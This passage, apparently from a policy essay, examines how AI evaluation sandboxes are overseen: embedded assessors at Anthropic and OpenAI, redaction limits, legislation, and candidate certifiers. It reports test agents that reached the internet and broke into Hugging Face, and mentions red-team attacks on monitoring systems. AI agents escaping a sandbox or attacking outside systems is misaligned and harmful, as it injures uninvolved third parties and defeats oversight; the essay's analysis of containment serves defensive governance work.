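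AEF-1 has also drawn criticism on independence, its main subject. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope could also affect a containment review, because an honest report might stop a profitable series of tests.

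An evaluator could satisfy all five schemes without ever letting a capable agent try to get out of its sandbox.

### What outside assessors have examined

Outsiders have tested parts of the containment at Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly the monitoring, by attacking them. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses with only one or two people, which is a reason to let outsiders attack the sandboxes and networks as well.

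METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face incident excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, so readers cannot learn from it whether the rebuilt network is any better. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked on containment more directly, by helping AISI change its test environments, but it did not give an independent verdict on them, and AISI announced the changes itself.

Embedded assessors could look more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models,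 as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms.

| Assessor | What it may inspect | What it may publish | Is containment in its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | It could be, but the first report was about how much AI speeds up research |
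| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Only whether safeguards would detect a model working against its developer |
| METR, at OpenAI | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Its findings, subject to redactions | Monitoring, in a second assessment agreed provisionally |
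| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, transcripts and a handful of models | Results for released models only, subject to redactions | No |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | No |

None of the five has been asked to find out whether an agent could reach the internet from a sandbox. Adding that task wouldn't require a new institution. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, already calls for embedded evaluators to assess serious incidents and companies' operational and safeguard practices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

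Transluce's current terms would limit what a containment review could make public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the executives will see them, but the public won't.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction matters because OpenAI's most serious error in June was its staff's decision to let a run continue, and an assessor would probably learn about a decision like that by talking to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be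 allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

Redactions are a problem at Anthropic too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so and to share its main conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. They would have an even stronger reason for secrecy in a containment review, because a network diagram would help an attacker. A certificate could show readers that the system had met a published standard without revealing the diagram.

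Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but the evaluators have less power because they can only investigate and report. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, the banking-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill explains that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, change its management or, in extreme cases, close. Hill adds that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses even with these powers.

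### Who answers for a shared test?

Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company checked.

A sensible split would have each party check what it controls. The developer decides which version of the model to share, removes the safeguards and issues the credentials. It can also cut off access to the model during a run, wherever the sandbox is. The outside evaluator usually controls the sandbox, the network and the grader, so it should test the connections and watch the agent's actions.

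Each side also needs information from the other. If a developer's own tests show that a new model is much better at finding software flaws than the last one, the evaluator needs to know this before it chooses a sandbox. The developer should see the results of the connection tests before it turns the model on.

Joint responsibility is less safe than it sounds, because each organisation may assume that the other has done the check. It would be better to make one named person responsible for each check and require someone at the other organisation to review the evidence. Either should be able to stop the run, but one person should have to authorise its start.

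Hiring an outside evaluator shouldn't relieve the developer of responsibility, since the developer chose to hand over a model without its usual safeguards. The evaluator also has duties, including protecting its systems from intruders. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and probed its infrastructure in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Its initial scan, which was a self-assessment, found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its tests.

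### What the law asks for

The EU has the firmest rules, but they include little on containing a test. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. The code calls for qualified independent evaluators in many cases. Its security measures mainly protect model weights, including from a model that tries to copy itself, and set no standard for keeping agents away from other people's servers. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act against these providers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

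It isn't settled who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. The ability to contain an agent would be an obvious addition to any such list, and adding it wouldn't require a new law.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 4 August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' offensive cyber abilities before release, which an executive order of 2 June had called for. Officials were discussing the next steps. The framework assesses how dangerous a model is but doesn't certify the infrastructure used for testing, even though more testing means more infrastructure to secure. Anthropic has also signed the White House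 Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that pledge without letting anyone inspect its sandboxes.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would go further on shutdown. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This would at least push developers to keep track of every running copy, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

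The bill's reporting rules are less helpful. They cover events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI could argue that this exempts the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a structured test, although one could also argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company. Lieu and Moran cited the attack when they introduced the bill, but its draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack. The exemption makes sense for simulated disasters, but it shouldn't apply once a test affects someone who never agreed to take part.

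Britain has no law on this, only a commitment the prime minister made in September. Its first substantial result was AISI's October paper, which leaves formal standards for later. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI can't compel a company even to share a model. They report that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but because it can lose access this easily, it is in a poor position to fail any company.

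### Who could certify it?

There are four plausible candidates, and each has a serious weakness.

| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High, since it builds sandboxes and attacks them | Good while developers cooperate | Developers don't pay it, but it runs similar tests itself | Could start soon, but has few specialists |
| Accredited private body | Strong at auditing; would need to hire experts on agents | By contract | The organisation under inspection usually pays | Slow to set up, then easy to expand |
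| Industry association | High, through its members | Easy to arrange | Weak, because members would write their own rules | Fast |
| Insurer | Good with familiar risks, but has few past claims to learn from | A condition of the policy | Loses money if an insured test goes wrong | Slow until there are more claims |

AISI is probably the most competent candidate. It wrote Inspect, published a benchmark for sandbox escapes and has first-hand experience of a test going wrong. That knowledge is at least as useful after its July incident as it was before. But AISI would be setting a standard for work it also does. It would have a reason to choose requirements that its own ranges could meet, and somebody else would have to inspect those ranges. The National Cyber Security Centre has the expertise, but it advised on the changes and would partly be judging its own advice.

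This conflict isn't unique to AISI. Defra had a similar one at Pirbright, where it both regulated and funded laboratories. METR assesses developers and also runs agents on its own platform. Its independence is better protected in one respect because it relies on donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Any organisation that knows enough to inspect this work has probably done some of it, so it is more realistic to bar organisations from inspecting their own tests than to look for inspectors with no connection to the field.

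A private certifier wouldn't run the tests itself, but it would face pressure from whoever pays it. Anthropic is already paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would help with certification too, because a developer couldn't punish a strict inspector by hiring a different one. It might also spare small evaluators a large bill.

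Accreditation would provide some protection against incompetent or overly friendly certifiers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for AI assurance firms, and that UKAS could certify the firms that meet them. This would be accreditation in the sense used here, since UKAS normally assesses the organisations that do the checking. The proposal divides the work sensibly, but it covers AI assurance in general, so someone would still have to write the requirements for containment.

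An industry association could move fastest. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group, is already planning a risk label, described in *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026), that would turn benchmark results into something a non-specialist can use. But the label is for models, not for the infrastructure that tests them. The Frontier Model Forum knows more about that infrastructure, but its members are the developers whose systems it would inspect. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum says frontier companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. Applied to certifiers, the same rule would exclude the Frontier Model Forum.

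In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected boilers for faults because they would have to pay for an explosion. An insurer of AI tests would have a similar reason to inspect evaluators, and could refuse to cover one with an open network. But it would care mainly about losses it had agreed to pay. A stranger who receives a malicious message from an agent may never make a claim, and a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not need insurance.

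Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR and Redwood investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verification or audits of any kind, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She would rather see the evidence made public so that standards can develop.

Her objection is strong against certifying that a sandbox will hold the next model, but much weaker against certifying that the sandbox had no route to the internet on a particular day, the credentials expired on time and the off switch worked. Inspectors already know how to check these things. An accredited private body, paid from a common fund, could do the checks, while a government institute supplied the escape tests and took no part in decisions about its own ranges. The certificate would have to expire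 whenever the sandbox's boundary changed. It would have covered most of what went wrong at Anthropic and AISI, but offered less protection against OpenAI's agents, which used flaws that no inspector knew about.
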